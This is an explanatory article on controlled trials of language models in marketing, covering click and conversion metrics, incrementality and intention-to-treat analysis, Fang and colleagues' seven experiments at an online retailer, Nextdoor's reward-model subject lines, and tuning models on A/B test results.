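# Language models in sales and advertising: how they perform against conventional methods

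## What the comparisons measure

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT made them familiar to the public in late 2022, and within a year retailers and advertising platforms were testing them on their own customers. The models compete with copywriters, chat staff, and older tools such as fixed templates and software that predicts who will click on what. Many of the resulting experiments report a single figure, such as a 10% rise in sales. To interpret that figure, readers need to know what the researchers counted, whom they included, and what they compared the model with.

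### Three jobs

Firms use language models to write marketing text (advertisements, email subject lines, product descriptions), to talk with customers, and to help decide who sees which message. Software for writing messages and software for targeting them developed separately. *Causal Value Attribution of Marketing Labels in LLM-Generated Ads* (2026) treats generating marketing content as one line of research and using machine learning to predict responses and personalise delivery as another. The prediction software is much older.

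In practice, a comparison can combine the effect of better wording with the effect of matching messages to customers. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments at a large cross-border online retailer, including one on push notifications. Staff had written roughly 2,000 messages for the comparison group, while the language model produced nearly 2.7 million for the other group. If customers who receive the model's messages buy more, either effect may be the reason, and the experiment cannot separate them.

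### Clicks, sales and extra sales

Suppose a lamp shop pays to show an advertisement once to each of 10,000 people. Of these, 300 click through to the shop's website and 9 buy a $50 lamp.

The click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the ad appeared. An ad that appears 10,000 times and gets 300 clicks has a CTR of 3%. The conversion rate is the share of people who do what the seller wants, which may be a purchase, a booking or a sign-up. If 9 of the 300 visitors buy, the conversion rate is also 3%. Some researchers instead divide by everyone who saw the ad, which would make it 0.09%, so it is worth checking the denominator. Revenue per visitor is total revenue divided by all visitors, including those who bought nothing. If the nine sales bring in $450, revenue per visitor is $1.50. This measure reflects both how many people buy and how much they spend.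 A chatbot that steers everyone to the cheapest product could raise the conversion rate without changing revenue per visitor.

Advertisers rely on CTR because clicks are more plentiful than sales. The lamp shop, for example, has 300 clicks to learn from but only 9 sales. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) call CTR a proxy for the real goal, purchases, which were too sparse to work with. A proxy can mislead, because an ad that hints at free lamps will collect clicks from people who leave as soon as they see the price.

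None of these numbers measures what the ad achieved, because some of the nine buyers would have bought a lamp anyway. Suppose six of them had already decided to buy one. The ad's incremental effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is then three sales worth $150. If the ad cost $200, it lost the shop money, even though it would look like a success in a report that credits it with all $450.

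Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, calculate the gap as one minus the ratio of incremental to credited conversions. For the lamp shop this is 1 − 3/9, so the ads did not cause two thirds of the conversions credited to them. The researchers, who work at TikTok, found that in several of its markets paid advertising was consistently credited with more new users than experiments could confirm. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, found the same tendency in 2,226 experimental results from 2019 and 2020 at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Crediting an ad with every conversion in the week after a click overstated the incremental number by a factor of 1.33 on average. They expect clicks on search ads to be even less reliable, because a person who searches for "desk lamp" usually wants one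 already. Click-based credit can also be too low, when people see an ad, never click, and buy later.

### Why the trials assign people at random

A shop cannot observe the same customer both with and without an ad. Comparing people who saw the ad with people who did not can mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives an example from Microsoft Office 365, where users who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. This is because heavy users run into more errors and are also more likely to stay.

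In an A/B test, a computer randomly assigns each person to version A (the control, usually whatever the firm does already) or version B (the treatment), and both run at the same time. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) explains that, with large groups, random assignment balances even traits that nobody can measure, such as a half-formed plan to buy. Any systematic difference in sales must then come from the treatment. If the control group sees no ad, that difference is the ad's incremental effect. If one group sees an ad by a copywriter and the other sees an ad by a language model, the test shows which ad did better, but not how many of the sales would have happened without any ad.

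Firms run experiments because their hunches are often wrong. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the measure they were meant to improve, so it is not unusual for a language model to fail to raise sales.

Chance also affects the results. Suppose the lamp shop shows each of two ads to 10,000 people, and one brings 9 buyers and the other 12. The second ad brought a third more buyers, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 fewer buyers to 12 more. That range is a 95% confidence interval. If the shop repeated the experiment many times and computed a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true difference. When the range includes zero, researchers call the result "not statistically significant". Such a result shows neither that one ad is better nor that the two are equally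 good. Because purchases are rare, the intervals are wide, and trials that count sales need far more people than trials that count clicks.

### Counting the people who never used it

Suppose the shop installs a sales agent, a language model that chats with visitors in order to make a sale. It assigns 5,000 visitors to a site with the agent and 5,000 to a site without it. In each group 100 people buy, so the agent has added no sales. Within the first group, however, 40 of the 400 people who start a chat buy, a conversion rate of 10%, compared with 60 of the 4,600 who don't, or 1.3%. Comparing only these two rates would make it appear that the agent makes people nearly eight times as likely to buy. The rates differ because people who were already about to buy a lamp had questions about it, and so were more likely to start a chat.

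Intention-to-treat analysis guards against this mistake by comparing everyone assigned to one version with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they used what they were offered. Most of the people counted never used the agent, but including them keeps the groups comparable, because the control group contains people who would have chatted and no one can identify them. Lewis and colleagues point out the same problem with clicks. People in a group that never saw the ad had no chance to click on it, so those who did click have no fair comparison group.

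*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), the largest trial of a sales agent in this field, tested an agent called Javo on 100 websites. Tannenbaum runs the company that makes Javo. The main result was a 10.0% rise in revenue per visitor, with a confidence interval from 5.1% to 14.9%. This figure covers all visitors to the sites that sell online, but only about 8% of the visitors who were offered Javo sent it a message, so the effect on those who used it is diluted. The figure for all visitors is also the one an owner needs when deciding whether to install the agent.

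Researchers can work back from the people assigned to the people reached. Gordon and colleagues divide the difference between the two groups by the share of the treatment group that actually saw the ad:

effect on those reached = (average in treatment group − average in control group) ÷ share reached

In the median Meta experiment, the treatment reached 76.3% of the people assigned to it, so correcting for those it missed changes the estimate only modestly. In the push-message test at the online retailer, only about 40% of the treatment group received an AI-written message. Sales rose by an estimated 1.6% across the whole group, and Fang and colleagues estimate a rise of about 4% among those who received a message, assuming the platform picked them at random. The first estimate is not statistically firm, and neither is the second, because dividing by 0.4 widens the confidence interval by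 the same factor as the estimate. This correction also fails if the treatment affects people counted as not reached, such as visitors who find a chat window irritating and leave.

Comparing only the people who chatted is fair in one case, when two agents share the same chat window and greeting. Visitors then decide whether to write before either model has produced any text, so the model cannot influence who chats. Tannenbaum compares Javo with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 this way. The method is not fair for the comparison with human staff, whose chat window looked different and drew fewer visitors (5.8%).

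### Compared with what?

Most results are relative changes. If 2.0% of visitors used to buy and 2.2% do now, the conversion rate has risen by 10% in relative terms, or by 0.2 percentage points. The baseline, meaning whatever method produced the 2.0%, affects the result at least as much as the model does.

Fang and colleagues' pre-sale chatbot is the clearest example of how the choice of baseline changes the result, because the retailer tested it against more than one in 2023. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with an automatic notice that no customer service was available. The estimated gain over human staff was 3.7%, but the published standard error gives a confidence interval of roughly −6% to +14%, so the chatbot may have done somewhat worse than the staff or much better. When the retailer let the chatbot pass difficult questions to people, sales were 25.0% higher than with no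 service and 11.5% higher than with staff alone, though the second difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The main baselines, from the least demanding to the most, are these:

| Baseline | What "AI raised sales by 10%" then means | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No service | Some help sells more than none. Cheaper software might have done as well. | Fang and colleagues: a notice that service is unavailable. Tannenbaum: the website as it was. |
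| A template or older software | The model improves on fixed text or on a program the firm already had. | Fang and colleagues: product search with literal translation. |
| Another language model | One model, or one way of training it, beats another. People do not come into it. | Jiang and colleagues: a model trained to imitate sample ads. Tannenbaum: GPT-5.2. |
| An average employee | The model outsells the staff a firm really has, on their normal shifts. | Fang and colleagues and Tannenbaum: live-chat staff. |
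| An expert | The model outsells people chosen for their skill or long experience. | Tannenbaum: sellers with five or more years' experience, in simulated sales chats. |

The order is only approximate. Javo's revenue per visitor was 10.0% above that of sites with no agent, but 16.9% above that of sites with GPT-5.2. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the GPT-5.2 agent did worse than no agent, so beating another model can be easier than beating no agent at all. "No service" can also mean different things. A shopper who asks a question and is told that nobody will answer may leave annoyed, which would make the chatbot look better by comparison. Fang and colleagues ran the extra comparisons partly for that reason. Their 16.3% applies only to people who had asked for help, while Tannenbaum's 10.0% applies to everyone who visited, so the two cannot be ranked against each other.

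The comparison with experts has the least evidence behind it. Tannenbaum had 12 experienced sellers hold text chats with a language model that played the customer in place of a real one. The sellers scored 6.88 out of 10 and Javo scored 7.01, but Javo's confidence interval (6.87 to 7.15) includes the sellers' score.

### What a language model has learned before it sells anything

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and its internal settings are adjusted to make the correct prediction more likely. It learns grammar, facts and the style of advertisements this way. Post-training then adapts it to particular tasks. The developer gives it sample answers to imitate, and asks people to pick the better answer from each of a set of pairs. The developer usually uses those choices to build a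 reward model, a second program that scores text by how much people are likely to prefer it, and then adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Developers also train newer models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code.

A lamp shop's sales figures appear in neither the data used to train a language model nor the ratings people give its answers. OpenAI lists publicly available internet information among the training data for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic describes the data for its Claude Fable 5 as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and computer-generated text. The public internet contains many advertisements but rarely records how many people bought something after reading one. The shop keeps that information in its own order system. The people who rate answers cannot supply it either, because they judge whether a text is clear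 and helpful and are not shopping for a lamp. Using the model does not by itself add the shop's sales to the training data. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a third-party data sheet, OpenAI does not train on what businesses send through its programming interface unless they opt in.

A general-purpose model's training therefore covers what advertisements look like and what raters prefer, but it takes a trial to show whether that increases sales. Developers can add commercial evidence in further post-training, as Meta did when it trained an ad-writing model on past clicks. Javo learned from 4.6 million commercial conversations, but Tannenbaum removed every conversation that mentioned one of the 100 test sites, so even Javo had not learned from conversations about those shops.

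Models have also improved so quickly that a result is hard to interpret without its date. Fang and colleagues' experiments ran from September 2023 to June 2024. Jiang and colleagues' trial, from February to April 2024, used a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which was small even then. Tannenbaum chose GPT-5.2 in April 2026 because it scored best among the leading models in a pilot run of a sales benchmark, and kept it fixed until the trial closed on 30 September. By then the system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) had been out for about four weeks. A failure from 2024 is weak evidence about how a current model would perform, and a specialised agent's lead over GPT-5.2 may not hold against GPT-5.2's successors.

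## Seven uses of generative AI at one online retailer

Fang and colleagues analysed seven experiments on a shopping platform with buyers in more than 100 countries. Hundreds of thousands of mostly small businesses sell there, alongside the platform itself. In 2023 the platform began adding generative AI, software that produces text or images (here mostly text), to parts of its business. Prices did not change during the trials, and fewer than 1% of customers took part in more than one. One technical team built all seven systems, which avoids the differences in skill between companies that often make trials hard to compare.

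Fang and colleagues do not name the platform, but it probably belongs to Alibaba International. Kaifu Zhang, one of the five authors, was an employee of the platform during the project, and Antara News' *Alibaba International's generative AI toolkit now used by half a million merchants* identifies a Kaifu Zhang as vice president of Alibaba International. The platform had more than 60 AI applications and over a billion AI requests a day by mid-2025, and TechNode Global's *Alibaba International launches new AI agents to boost efficiency for global merchants* gives almost the same figures for Alibaba International. Two other authors, Fang and Yuan, were consultants for the platform.

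The table lists the seven uses. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which follow from the published standard errors.

| Use | Baseline | Sample and duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-sale chatbot | Automatic notice that no service is available | 44,614 customers who asked for help; two months, September–October 2023 | Sales +16.3% (+5% to +28%) |
| Search query refinement | Literal translation of the query | 1,849,382 customers; nine days in each of three languages, May–June 2024 | Sales +2.9% (+0.1% to +5.7%) |
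| Product descriptions | Existing descriptions, many of them very short or missing | 4,772,937 customers; one week in each of five languages, December 2023 | Sales +2.1% (+0.4% to +3.7%) |
| Push messages | About 2,000 messages by staff | 13,715,528 customers; first day of a month-long trial, December 2023 | Sales +1.6% (−4.8% to +8.0%) |
| Google ad titles | Sellers' own titles | 1,244,016 products; 12 days, January 2024 | Sales −4.5% (−12.5% to +3.4%) |
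| Chargeback defence | Sellers, then a few outsourced workers | About 30,000 customers; two months, October–December 2023 | Success rate +15% (no interval) |
| Live chat translation | Agents in the Philippines writing in English | About 200,000 customers; one month, October 2023 | Satisfaction +5.2% (no interval) |

The chargeback and translation results deserve the least weight, because the retailer's own analysts produced both estimates, Fang and colleagues could not check them against the raw data, and neither one measures sales. A chargeback happens when a customer asks a bank to take back a payment, for example because a parcel never arrived. Sellers can contest it, but on this platform they ignored more than half of these disputes. Three to five outsourced workers then responded for them, mostly with template letters. The AI system instead collected the order and delivery records and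 wrote a defence for each case. In the translation trial, the AI translated both sides of chats between agents in the Philippines and customers who did not speak English. The retailer used these agents because native speakers of the customers' languages cost roughly three times as much. A single survey question at the end measured satisfaction.

### Answering questions and finding products

The chatbot has by far the largest result, and most of it comes from answering customers at all. The published estimates imply that the average customer spent $1.69 with the notice, $1.89 with human staff, $1.96 with the chatbot, and $2.11 when the chatbot could hand difficult questions to staff. Human staff would therefore have delivered about three quarters of the chatbot's gain over the notice. Customers who talked to the chatbot were an estimated 1.0% less likely to buy than customers who talked to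 staff, with an interval from −7.8% to +5.8%. Tannenbaum likewise found no significant advantage over human staff for a later sales agent, though the agent cost only 1.8% as much per conversation.

The search trial tested a new way of translating customers' searches into English, the language in which the platform stores product information. The old system translated the words literally, while the new one used AI to infer what the customer wanted and write a matching English query. Customers saw about as many products as before but clicked on 1.1% more of them, and they were 1.2% more likely to buy. Once they had opened a product page, they were no more likely to order than the control group. This fits with the AI having improved the list of results, since it didn't change the product pages.

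The trial covered Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which the platform chose partly because its existing translation of them was poor. The 2.9% gain is probably larger than the same system would have achieved in Spanish or French. The lower end of the interval is also barely above zero.

The product description trial addressed missing text. Most of the goods the platform sells itself come from Chinese vendors, who usually present products in pictures containing a little Chinese text. Nearly half of these products had little or no written description. The AI wrote structured descriptions for about 45,000 products in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Korean, and the site placed them above any existing text. The trial therefore measured the value of adding AI text, not of replacing human text with it.

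### Push messages gained and Google titles did not

Fang and colleagues write in their introduction that AI had no detectable effect on sales in advertising, yet they count four of the five uses with detailed data as gains. The push-message results show how both can be true. Customers in the treatment group clicked 3.1% more often (2.3% to 3.9%) and were 3.0% more likely to buy (0.3% to 5.6%), but the 1.6% rise in their spending was not statistically significant.

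Even 13.7 million people were too few to measure sales well, because only 0.16% bought anything that day. Average spending was 2.5 cents per person, while the standard deviation, a measure of how much spending varies between people, was $1.51, or 60 times the average.

The trial is also a weak test because only about 40% of the treatment group received an AI-written message and the analysis covers a single day. After correcting for the first problem, the estimated rise in clicks among those who received one is about 7.7%. People may click on an unfamiliar kind of message out of curiosity, and one day of data cannot show whether they would still do so after a month.

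The platform pays to show its products in the sponsored part of Google Shopping, where advertisers bid for space. Ads with AI-written titles did worse there than ads with the sellers' own titles on every measure, although only the differences in views and clicks were statistically significant. The AI-titled ads got 7.7% fewer views and 10.3% fewer clicks. They lost clicks mainly because Google showed them less often, as clicks per view fell by only about 3%.

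For one pair of cycling sunglasses, the seller's title began with "2024 New Arrival", while the AI version dropped those words and began with "Men's Polarized". Google gives the first few words the most prominence, so the change may have drawn less attention to the ad. Fang and colleagues think the model left out words that help sell products because nobody had tuned it for advertising. They also suggest that Google may have given the new titles lower quality scores, or recognised them as AI-written and demoted them. These explanations are guesses. No group of products received titles from a tuned model, so the trial cannot show whether tuning would have fixed the problem. Trials with customer response data address that question more directly.

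Assigning products, rather than people, at random can also exaggerate the difference between the groups, because products from the same platform can compete for the same ad space. If a pair of sunglasses with an AI title lost its place to a pair with a seller's title, the treatment group would lose a view and the control group would gain one.

### More buyers, and about the same baskets

In the chatbot trial, about 6.0% of the customers who got the notice bought something, spending $27.96 each on average. With the chatbot, 7.3% bought something, spending an average of $26.70. The gain in sales came entirely from the larger share of customers who bought.

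Fang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about AI across the platform, and the estimates for the chatbot and the push messages support it. The results of the search trial are less clear. The conversion rate rose by 1.2% and the average basket by 1.5%, so larger baskets may have contributed at least half of the 2.9% gain in sales. The increase in basket size could easily be due to chance, since its interval runs from −1.1% to +4.1%, but the trial does not show that baskets stayed the same size. Comparing baskets is also less reliable than comparing total sales, because it leaves out everyone who did not buy. If AI persuades some hesitant customers to make a small purchase, the average basket shrinks even when nobody else changes their behaviour.

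A shop can also raise sales by persuading people to buy things they later return, so the researchers measured the share of orders returned within a year and the share of ratings that gave four or five stars. The return rate fell by 3.9% with the AI product descriptions, as expected if customers better understood what they were buying, and by 11.4% in the push-message trial. There was no clear change for search or the chatbot, and ratings did not get significantly worse anywhere.

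This is mildly reassuring, but the chatbot trial had only about 3,000 buyers, and the data are consistent with anything from a 9% fall in the return rate to a 13% rise. The fall in the return rate from push messages looks too large, because orders rose by only 2.8%. Even if customers had kept every one of the extra orders, the return rate would have fallen by less than 3%. Either the messages also changed what other customers bought, or chance has inflated the estimate.

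### Customers who had bought little

The effects varied widely between customers around these averages. The researchers divided customers into two groups by how much they had spent on the platform in the 30 days before each trial. The last column gives the probability of a gap between the groups at least as large as the one observed if AI had the same percentage effect on both.

| Use | Change in sales, low recent spending | Change in sales, high recent spending | Probability of such a gap by chance |
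|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-sale chatbot | +27.8% | +6.8% | 6% |
| Search query refinement | +7.5% | −0.6% | 0.5% |
| Product descriptions | +5.6% | 0.0% | under 0.1% |
| Push messages | +20.6% | −5.9% | under 0.1% |

Fang and colleagues describe the customers who gained most as less experienced. They suggest that these customers are worse at wording searches, know less about the products and rely more on the site's help. That is plausible, but recent spending is a loose measure of experience. Someone who has used the platform for eight years but bought nothing last month counts as inexperienced. When the researchers divided customers by how long ago they had registered, newer customers again had larger estimated gains in sales, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of the four trials. The pattern may reflect how much money customers have left to spend this month as much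 as their experience with online shopping.

The push-message figure needs particular caution. If only 40% of these customers received an AI-written message, a 20.6% rise across the group means that sales to the recipients rose by about half. Changing the text of a phone notification is unlikely to have such a large effect. The messages may well have increased sales, but probably by much less.

The evidence about sellers is weaker. Columbia Business School, where two of the authors work, announced that smaller and newer sellers had benefited more. The June 2026 version of the paper describes those differences as imprecise, and most are not statistically significant. The exceptions are mainly in the search trial, where sellers with fewer staff accounts gained 5.2% and those with more gained 0.2%.

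### The estimate of $5 per customer per year

Fang and colleagues combine the four positive results into a single figure of $4.63 to $5.18 in extra sales per customer per year. For each use, they multiply the gain per customer during the trial by the number of such periods in a year:

annual gain = gain per customer in the trial × (one year ÷ length of the trial)

Search contributes the most, at $2.63 a year. Customers spent 6.48 cents more during a nine-day trial, and a year contains about 40.6 such periods. The chatbot adds $1.31 to $1.64, product descriptions add $0.54, and push messages add $0.15 to $0.37. The lower chatbot figure compares staff plus chatbot with staff alone, and the higher push-message figure assumes that everyone in the treatment group had received an AI-written message.

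This calculation makes generous assumptions. It treats the length of each trial as the typical interval between uses, so the average customer asks the chatbot a pre-sale question every two months and searches every nine days. It also applies the search gain from three poorly served languages to everyone. By the same calculation, the confidence interval for that gain is about $0.13 to $5.13 a year, so the uncertainty about search alone is as large as the total.

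The sum also includes only the uses that had positive results. The researchers leave out the Google titles because they think the platform can easily correct that failure, but a company deciding whether to try AI in seven places does not know beforehand which ones will fail. Finally, the figure measures sales, not profit. The researchers did not have the full cost of building and running the systems, and the cost of the goods would also have to be subtracted. About $5 is best read as an optimistic estimate of revenue.

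### Does the gain depend on what the AI replaces?

Fang and colleagues attribute the spread of results mainly to the baseline, arguing that AI adds most where the existing service is poor or absent. Comparing the seven uses is weak evidence for this because the trials also differ in date, length, customers and task. The baseline alone does not explain why the Google titles performed worse, so the researchers also cite the lack of tuning.

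Comparisons within a single task are more convincing. The same chatbot's gain was far smaller when it was compared with human staff than with the notice. For product descriptions, the researchers also split the English-language results by the length of the original text. AI text raised sales by 6.5% where the original had fewer than 50 words. For longer originals, the estimated change was almost zero, give or take about 4%.

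The second test gives some support, though not conclusive, to the idea that AI text helps most where text is missing. The conversion rate rose by 2.4% for products with short descriptions and by 1.6% for those with long ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap in sales between the two groups comes from how much buyers spent, which AI supposedly does not affect.

Trials at other companies mostly gave similar results. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026), a review of AI-written notifications in social media, food delivery and online shopping, puts the gains in click-through rate at between 1% and 14.5%. It reports the largest gains where the old templates were crudest, and warns that companies often changed other parts of the system at the same time. In *PushGen* (2025), a new model raised the click-through rate by 14.1% where it replaced older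 machine-written messages, and by 4.0% across all messages, including those written by people. The second figure is lower at least partly because the new model left the human-written messages in place, so the difference does not show that those messages are harder to improve on.

*Relevance Matters* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a new language model for rewriting search queries at JD.com, a large Chinese retailer, with the company's previous model, which was already good. In a seven-day test on 10% of traffic, the conversion rate rose by 0.18% and the value per visitor by 0.11%. Those gains are far below the 2.9% that Fang and colleagues report against literal translation. They are also small enough to doubt, particularly as the overall gain in value is lower than the gain in each of its three component groups (0.24% for common searches, 0.43% for moderately common ones and 0.49%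 for rare ones).

A trial on AliExpress, a marketplace owned by Alibaba International, suggests the opposite. The system in *SAM-D2Q* (2026) used a language model to predict what shoppers might type when looking for each product, and added those phrases to the search index. The existing search engine was already fairly advanced, since it rewrote queries and added synonyms. Even so, the total value of goods sold rose by 3.4% in a three-week test in June 2025, slightly more than in the trial against literal translation.

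This is probably because the existing engine worked mainly on the shopper's words, while the new system worked on the words in the product listings. Even when the existing system is sophisticated, the benefit of adding AI depends on the particular gap it fills. Some gaps are easier to see than others. A company can count unanswered questions or blank descriptions before it spends any money, but it would have more trouble noticing that its listings lack the phrases shoppers use.

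### What short trials in one company leave open

The platform's managers chose the seven uses because they looked promising, affordable and technically feasible. A company that picked tasks at random would probably see smaller gains. The results don't cover uses such as setting prices or managing stock.

None of the trials lasted longer than about two months, and the search, description and advertising results cover between one day and 12 days per customer group. The researchers followed returns for a year, but they had no data on whether customers came back to buy again. They also could not tell whether customers would have made the extra purchases later anyway. If better search helps a customer find a coat this week that they would otherwise have found next week, a short trial counts the whole price as a gain. The researchers found no significant change in what people bought elsewhere on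 the platform during the trials, but they could not publish those tables because the data are commercially sensitive.

The experiments also did not include competitors. Some of the extra customers may have bought from this platform instead of a rival, in which case the advantage would fade as rivals adopted the same tools. Alternatively, total spending might grow if AI makes shopping easier everywhere. An experiment inside one company cannot distinguish between these two effects.

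The platform went from a handful of AI applications in 2023 to more than 40 in 2024 and over 60 in 2025. Daily requests to its AI tools rose from about 50 million to more than a billion between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Fang and colleagues see this growth as a sign that the returns exceed the costs, but the evidence is indirect, since companies also expand projects because they expect future returns. The growth also means that if these experiments were repeated today, many of the control customers would already be using AI, and the new system would have to improve on that.

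## Email subject lines and search ads written with and without response data

An earlier trial at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, came closer to showing whether tuning helps than the trial of AI-written Google titles, which could not show it. In 2023 Nextdoor tested ChatGPT on its email subject lines, first alone and then with a second model trained on response data, meaning records of what people clicked on or bought. ChatGPT did worse alone than the simple rule Nextdoor already used, but slightly better than that rule when combined with the second model.

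### Choosing between two subject lines at Nextdoor

Nextdoor emails its users single posts that might interest them, and it used to take the first few words of the post as the subject line. This worked when a post began with its main point, but a post that began with a greeting got a subject line such as "Good morning neighbors."

For a post beginning "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", ChatGPT wrote the subject line "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" This explained the post better than the old line, but its click-through rate was only 56% of the old line's. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) remark in *Let AI Entertain You* that it looks like a marketing phrase. Subject lines that ChatGPT wrote from scratch reduced visits to Nextdoor by 6.5% compared with the old rule. Asking it to extract the most interesting part of the post, without rewriting it, cut the loss to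 2.8%.

The researchers then added a reward model to choose between the old line and ChatGPT's. The system worked in five steps:

1. For each post in an A/B test, some users got the old subject line and others got ChatGPT's.
2. The researchers declared a winner if the two click-through rates differed by more than 10%. They dropped posts with smaller differences and posts that had gone out fewer than 300 times. This left about 50,000 training examples, of which ChatGPT had won 40%.
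3. A small GPT-3 model learned from these examples to read a post with a subject line and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the line was engaging. The probability it gave to "yes" became the line's score.
4. For each new post, the reward model scored both lines, and Nextdoor sent out the one with the higher score.
5. Nextdoor compared the reward model's predictions with new clicks every day, and retrained it if its accuracy fell by more than 10%.

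Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Large Language Models for Social Networks* that this system raised visits by 1%, weekly active users by 0.4% and Nextdoor's advertising revenue by 1% compared with the old rule. They give no confidence intervals.

The reward model picked the winning line in 66.85% of past comparisons, only about 7 percentage points more often than if it had always chosen the old line. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was right 42.5% of the time without training for the task, which is worse than chance. Always choosing ChatGPT's line would have been right about 40% of the time, so GPT-3.5 may have tended to pick lines in its own style.

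Some of the reward model's apparent mistakes were probably errors in the data. Nextdoor sent each post about 600 times on average. If each subject line went out in half of those emails and 5% of people clicked, each line would get about 15 clicks. Two extra clicks for one line would then be enough to declare it the winner, and differences that small often arise by chance.

The reward model also identified only 37% of the posts on which ChatGPT's subject line had won, and it was right in 67% of the cases where it preferred ChatGPT's line. If ChatGPT won on 40% of posts, as in the training data, the reward model chose ChatGPT's line for about 22% of all posts (0.40 × 0.37 ÷ 0.67). Most emails therefore kept their old subject lines, which helps to explain why the gain was so small.

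Many of those choices may have been easy. In one correct choice, the reward model replaced "Good morning neighbors." with "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car". A simple rule that called ChatGPT whenever a post opened with a greeting might have captured part of the same gain without click data. The published tests do not include that baseline.

Nextdoor tried two ways to make better use of its click data. One was to have ChatGPT write up to five subject lines for the reward model to choose from. The best of five scored 42% higher than a single line, but in a live test the extra candidates did not clearly improve engagement. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to noise from a technical difference in how the test ran. Another possible explanation is that having more candidates may make an imperfect reward model more likely to choose a line that it scores too highly.

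The other way was to train the writing model itself on the winning lines. The reward model rated the trained model's lines at least as highly as the old ones 84% of the time, but nearly three quarters of those lines were identical to the old ones. The old rule had won in most of the training examples, so the writing model had learned to copy the beginning of the post.

Nextdoor also tested ChatGPT without a reward model on push notifications and on emails inviting people to join. The best notifications, which used text extracted from the post, had an open rate 5.9% below that of the original wording. Notifications phrased as questions did worst, at 13.7% below. The invitations did not increase the number of people who joined, even after Nextdoor's editors rewrote ChatGPT's text.

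### Emails from shops and game companies

Untuned models have had better results elsewhere. *Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) describes three randomised trials in which a video game company emailed more than a million users. In the best cases, revising the emails with AI raised open rates by 22% and click rates by 20%. The effects on whether players stayed with the company were mixed.

At Mercari, an online marketplace, a general-purpose model wrote email titles from a list of the items each email recommended. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025) calls the results, from over a million users, encouraging but not definitive, and proposes repeating the experiment with more statistical power.

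The results may differ from Nextdoor's because the model replaced a different kind of text. Nextdoor's old subject lines were a neighbour's own words about something nearby, and ChatGPT made them sound like advertising. A shop's emails already sound like advertising, so a model that writes that way does little harm. No trial has tested this explanation, but it would also account for why ChatGPT's push notifications failed at Nextdoor.

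### What a model learns from A/B tests

Training the language model that writes the subject lines has worked better for marketing emails than it did at Nextdoor. In *Causal Alignment*, Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra tuned language models on the outcomes of A/B tests. According to *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025), the tuned models' subject lines had a higher click-through rate than lines written by people. Human-written lines are a more demanding baseline than Nextdoor's, which was the first few words of a post. The higher click-through rate alone does not show that the tuning helped, because an untuned model might also have beaten the human writers. The study also measured clicks rather than sales.

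A/B tests run by Upworthy, a website known for its catchy headlines, suggest that test results contain information general-purpose models lack. Researchers have used Upworthy's 32,487 tests, which covered 150,817 combinations of headlines and other content, to check whether models can predict the winner. *LOLA* (2024) found that prompted models identified the catchier of two headlines at most 65% of the time. Models trained on the test results, including an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, were right 82–84% of the time.

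A live test with enough readers was still more accurate than any of these models. LOLA therefore combines the two. It starts with the model's prediction, then sends more readers to the headlines that are getting the most clicks. In simulations on Upworthy's data, this got more clicks than an ordinary A/B test or a model alone. The advantage was largest when there were few readers or many headlines, as there would be for a small shop that can't spare thousands of readers to test a bad headline.

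Models can also learn to overuse attention-grabbing words from the same data. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, standard tuning on A/B tests increased the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%, made the language more exaggerated and narrowed the vocabulary. The tests record which headline won but not why, so tuning on them doesn't teach a model to reserve "shocking" for shocking stories. They also don't measure how readers respond when nearly half of all headlines use the word, because no reader in those tests saw such a page.

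The proposed remedy is to give the model explanations along with the results, for example, that a headline won because it left a question open. Sudhir (2026), who presented this work in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, still says that prompting an untuned model usually does not work and models need some training on engagement.

Many firms have years of sent emails but few A/B tests. Training a model on ordinary email records is riskier than training it on test results, because the time of sending can affect both the wording and the response. A lamp shop might put "gift" in its subject lines every December, when people buy more lamps anyway. A model trained on those emails could attribute the extra sales to the word and start using it in March. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* proposes a correction for such effects, but random assignment avoids the problem.

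### Search ads that use other kinds of data

A model can also receive information about the task without learning from clicks, as in *Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising* (Reisenbichler, Reutterer and Schweidel, *Marketing Science*, 2026). Reisenbichler and his colleagues ran search ads for a local IT company and an internationally known business school. They built their system on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, and tuned it on the style of search ads.

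For each search term, the system collected the most frequent keywords from the top ten unpaid search results and from the page the ad would link to. It then raised the probabilities of those words each time GPT-2 generated the next word. If a lamp shop's page often mentions "dimmable", the word becomes more likely to appear in the ad wherever it fits the sentence. The system also scored the finished texts and predicted what a click would cost, and people reviewed its output.

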